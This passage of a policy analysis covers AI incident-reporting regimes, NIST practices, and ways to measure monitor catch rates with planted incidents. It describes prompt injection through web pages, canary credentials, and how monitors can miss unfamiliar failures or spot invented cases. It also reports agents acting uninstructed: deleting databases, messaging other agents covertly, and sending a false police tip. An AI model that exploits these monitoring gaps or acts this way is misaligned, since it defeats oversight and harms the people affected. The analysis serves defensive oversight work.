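Wei and Heim do not propose one system. They offer a framework of seven choices, based on nine US industries: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens next. The main proposals and government measures of the past two years make these choices differently:

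| Design | Legal force | Near misses and lesser harms | After a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's recommendations | Changes to binding laws | Compulsory reports of near misses | Independent investigation of serious cases; developers plan repairs, and somebody checks them |
| Gailmard and colleagues' proposal | Binding at first only for severe events | Voluntary reports of lesser harms | Regulators use the data to revise the rules |
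| Practices by three US agencies, October 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary reports of near misses | Developers analyse causes and strengthen controls before restarting |
| White House task force's process | No statutory authority | Undecided in early November 2026 | Undecided in early November 2026 |

Gailmard and colleagues disagree with GovAI about where to begin. They fear that broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and recommend that governments start with a narrow definition and widen it as they gain experience, as the US drug regulator did with one of its monitoring systems. They would also use existing reporting channels where possible, so that a report of a failure in an AI medical device would go to the agency that already handles faulty devices.

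Voluntary reporting of near misses is sensible for AI in general, because regulators don't need a report of every wrong answer from a chatbot. It is less suitable for frontier developers, because outsiders are especially unlikely to hear about their near misses. A government could require near-miss reports from those few companies and keep reporting voluntary for everyone else. The number of reports would be manageable if the law defined a near miss narrowly, for example as a blocked attempt to enter another organization's systems.

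The voluntary US practices come closest to describing what good monitoring would involve. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

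According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have outside auditors assess their monitoring and should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. They can also place "canaries" where no agent should go, such as a fake password that sets off an alarm when an agent uses it.

The definitions leave out some events. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action does not count as "uninstructed" if an attacker directed it, for instance by hiding commands in a web page the agent reads. If an agent deletes a database on an attacker's orders, the deletion may therefore be listed as a cybersecurity incident but not as a control incident. Anyone who wants to know how often agents delete databases would have to check both lists.

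Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's ten practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One practice does tell developers to coordinate with affected parties, but the document is voluntary and gives those parties no right to be informed. The Philadelphia police learned of Anthropic's false tip 81 days after a model sent it, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach after 84 days.

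NIST is also planning guidance for a wider range of incidents. Its bulletin of 2 November 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among areas for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions to its main incident guide. That part could help the Porto furniture company, which has deployed an agent but does not train or test one.

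The White House has made the strongest demand but published the fewest details. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must report incidents immediately. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

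The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a system to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). In Hoefer's account of 3 November, the system was still to be designed. According to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael has said he would use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that don't cooperate. The threat may make companies report incidents they expect the government to discover anyway. It could also make them more guarded about other incidents, since the official who receives their reports would be threatening to penalize them. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so its position is closer to NASA's in aviation.

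### Measuring the catch rate with planted cases

None of GovAI's seven recommendations would by itself measure d, but planting invented incidents in a developer's logs can measure part of it. If the developer's reviewers catch 45 out of 50, the measured catch rate is 90%. With only 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 80%, so a cautious regulator would use the lower figure. The reviewers must not plant the incidents themselves, and whoever does needs to keep a list so that nobody later mistakes an invented break-in for a real one.

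Planted log entries test only the reviewers. They can't show how much activity the developer failed to log, or whether its managers would have reported a real incident. To test every step from logging to reporting, an outside team could have an agent attack a decoy system, without telling the staff on duty, and see whether a report reached the regulator. The developer's senior managers would have to approve the exercise, and the regulator would have to know about it.

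The harder problem is that planted cases may not resemble unknown failures, because testers can plant only what they have thought of. A tester in 2025 would probably have thought of an agent that stole a password, but might well not have thought of one that left messages for other agents on a chemistry teacher's website. AI reviewers may also recognize invented entries by their style, and so detect planted cases more reliably than real ones.

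Suppose reviewers catch 90% of familiar incidents but only 10% of unfamiliar ones, and half of all real incidents are unfamiliar. If every planted case is familiar, the test gives a catch rate of 90%, but the true rate is 50%. An empty record then appears consistent with at most about 3.3 expected incidents, when the correct limit is 6. If most real incidents are unfamiliar, the error is much larger.

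Regulators can reduce this problem by testing a developer's monitors on real incidents that other companies discovered after the developer built them. The new monitors that missed Anthropic's most worrying incident might have passed a test with invented cases. But nobody can test for a kind of failure that no company has yet found, so regulators should treat the measured catch rate as an optimistic estimate for such failures.

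### When monitoring duties could ease

A sceptic may fear that monitoring will never end, because officials who find nothing can always say they need to look for longer. Gailmard and colleagues mention two existing remedies, periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date. A sunset clause ends the duty to monitor whether or not anyone has monitored properly.

Bommasani and his co-authors suggest "if-then" protocols, in which governments decide in advance how they will respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about what the evidence will show can still agree on such a protocol. For monitoring, it could specify how long there must be no reports of harm before governments relax requirements.

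Suppose a government covers five frontier developers and is willing to ease their duties once it is 95% confident that their agents cause no more than two break-ins a year between them. Over Y years, an empty record limits the expected number of break-ins to 3/d, or 3/(dY) a year. Setting this equal to two gives the length of silence required, which is 3/(2d) years:

| Measured d | Silence required | Time required if one break-in is reported |
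|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 years | 47 years |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.75 | 2 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.9 | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

If monitoring is poor, the sceptic's fear is justified, because few companies would wait 30 years. But under this rule developers can shorten the wait by improving their monitoring. The government should set d using a cautious estimate of the share of incidents that end up being reported, not just the share of planted cases that reviewers catch. It should also require all five developers to open their logs, because the formula fails if one of them can hide all its incidents at once.

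The last column shows why a single report should lengthen the wait but not restart it. If one report restarted the wait, a developer with a month left would have a strong reason to conceal a break-in. The wait should restart if auditors find an incident that the developer knew about and hid.

After the required period with no detected harm, the government could replace the full yearly search of logs with a search of a sample, and quarterly reports with annual ones. Developers would still have to keep logs, report serious incidents and accept some planted cases. Otherwise the probability of detecting harm, d, would fall, and a later lack of reported harm would be only weak evidence of safety.

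New models complicate the rule, because three years without detected incidents among older agents are weaker evidence about a much more capable one. If every release restarted the clock, companies that release several models a year would never complete the three years. A reasonable compromise is to restart it only for the kinds of incident that a new ability makes more likely. For example, a large improvement in hacking ability would restart the full search for break-ins, but not the duty to study how a chatbot affects lonely users.

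The rule can't justify easing precautions against catastrophes. If a government will tolerate at most one catastrophe in a thousand years, the same formula requires more than 3,000 years without a report of one, even at a d of 0.9. Decisions about those risks have to rest on other evidence, such as tests of what models can do and how well their safeguards work.
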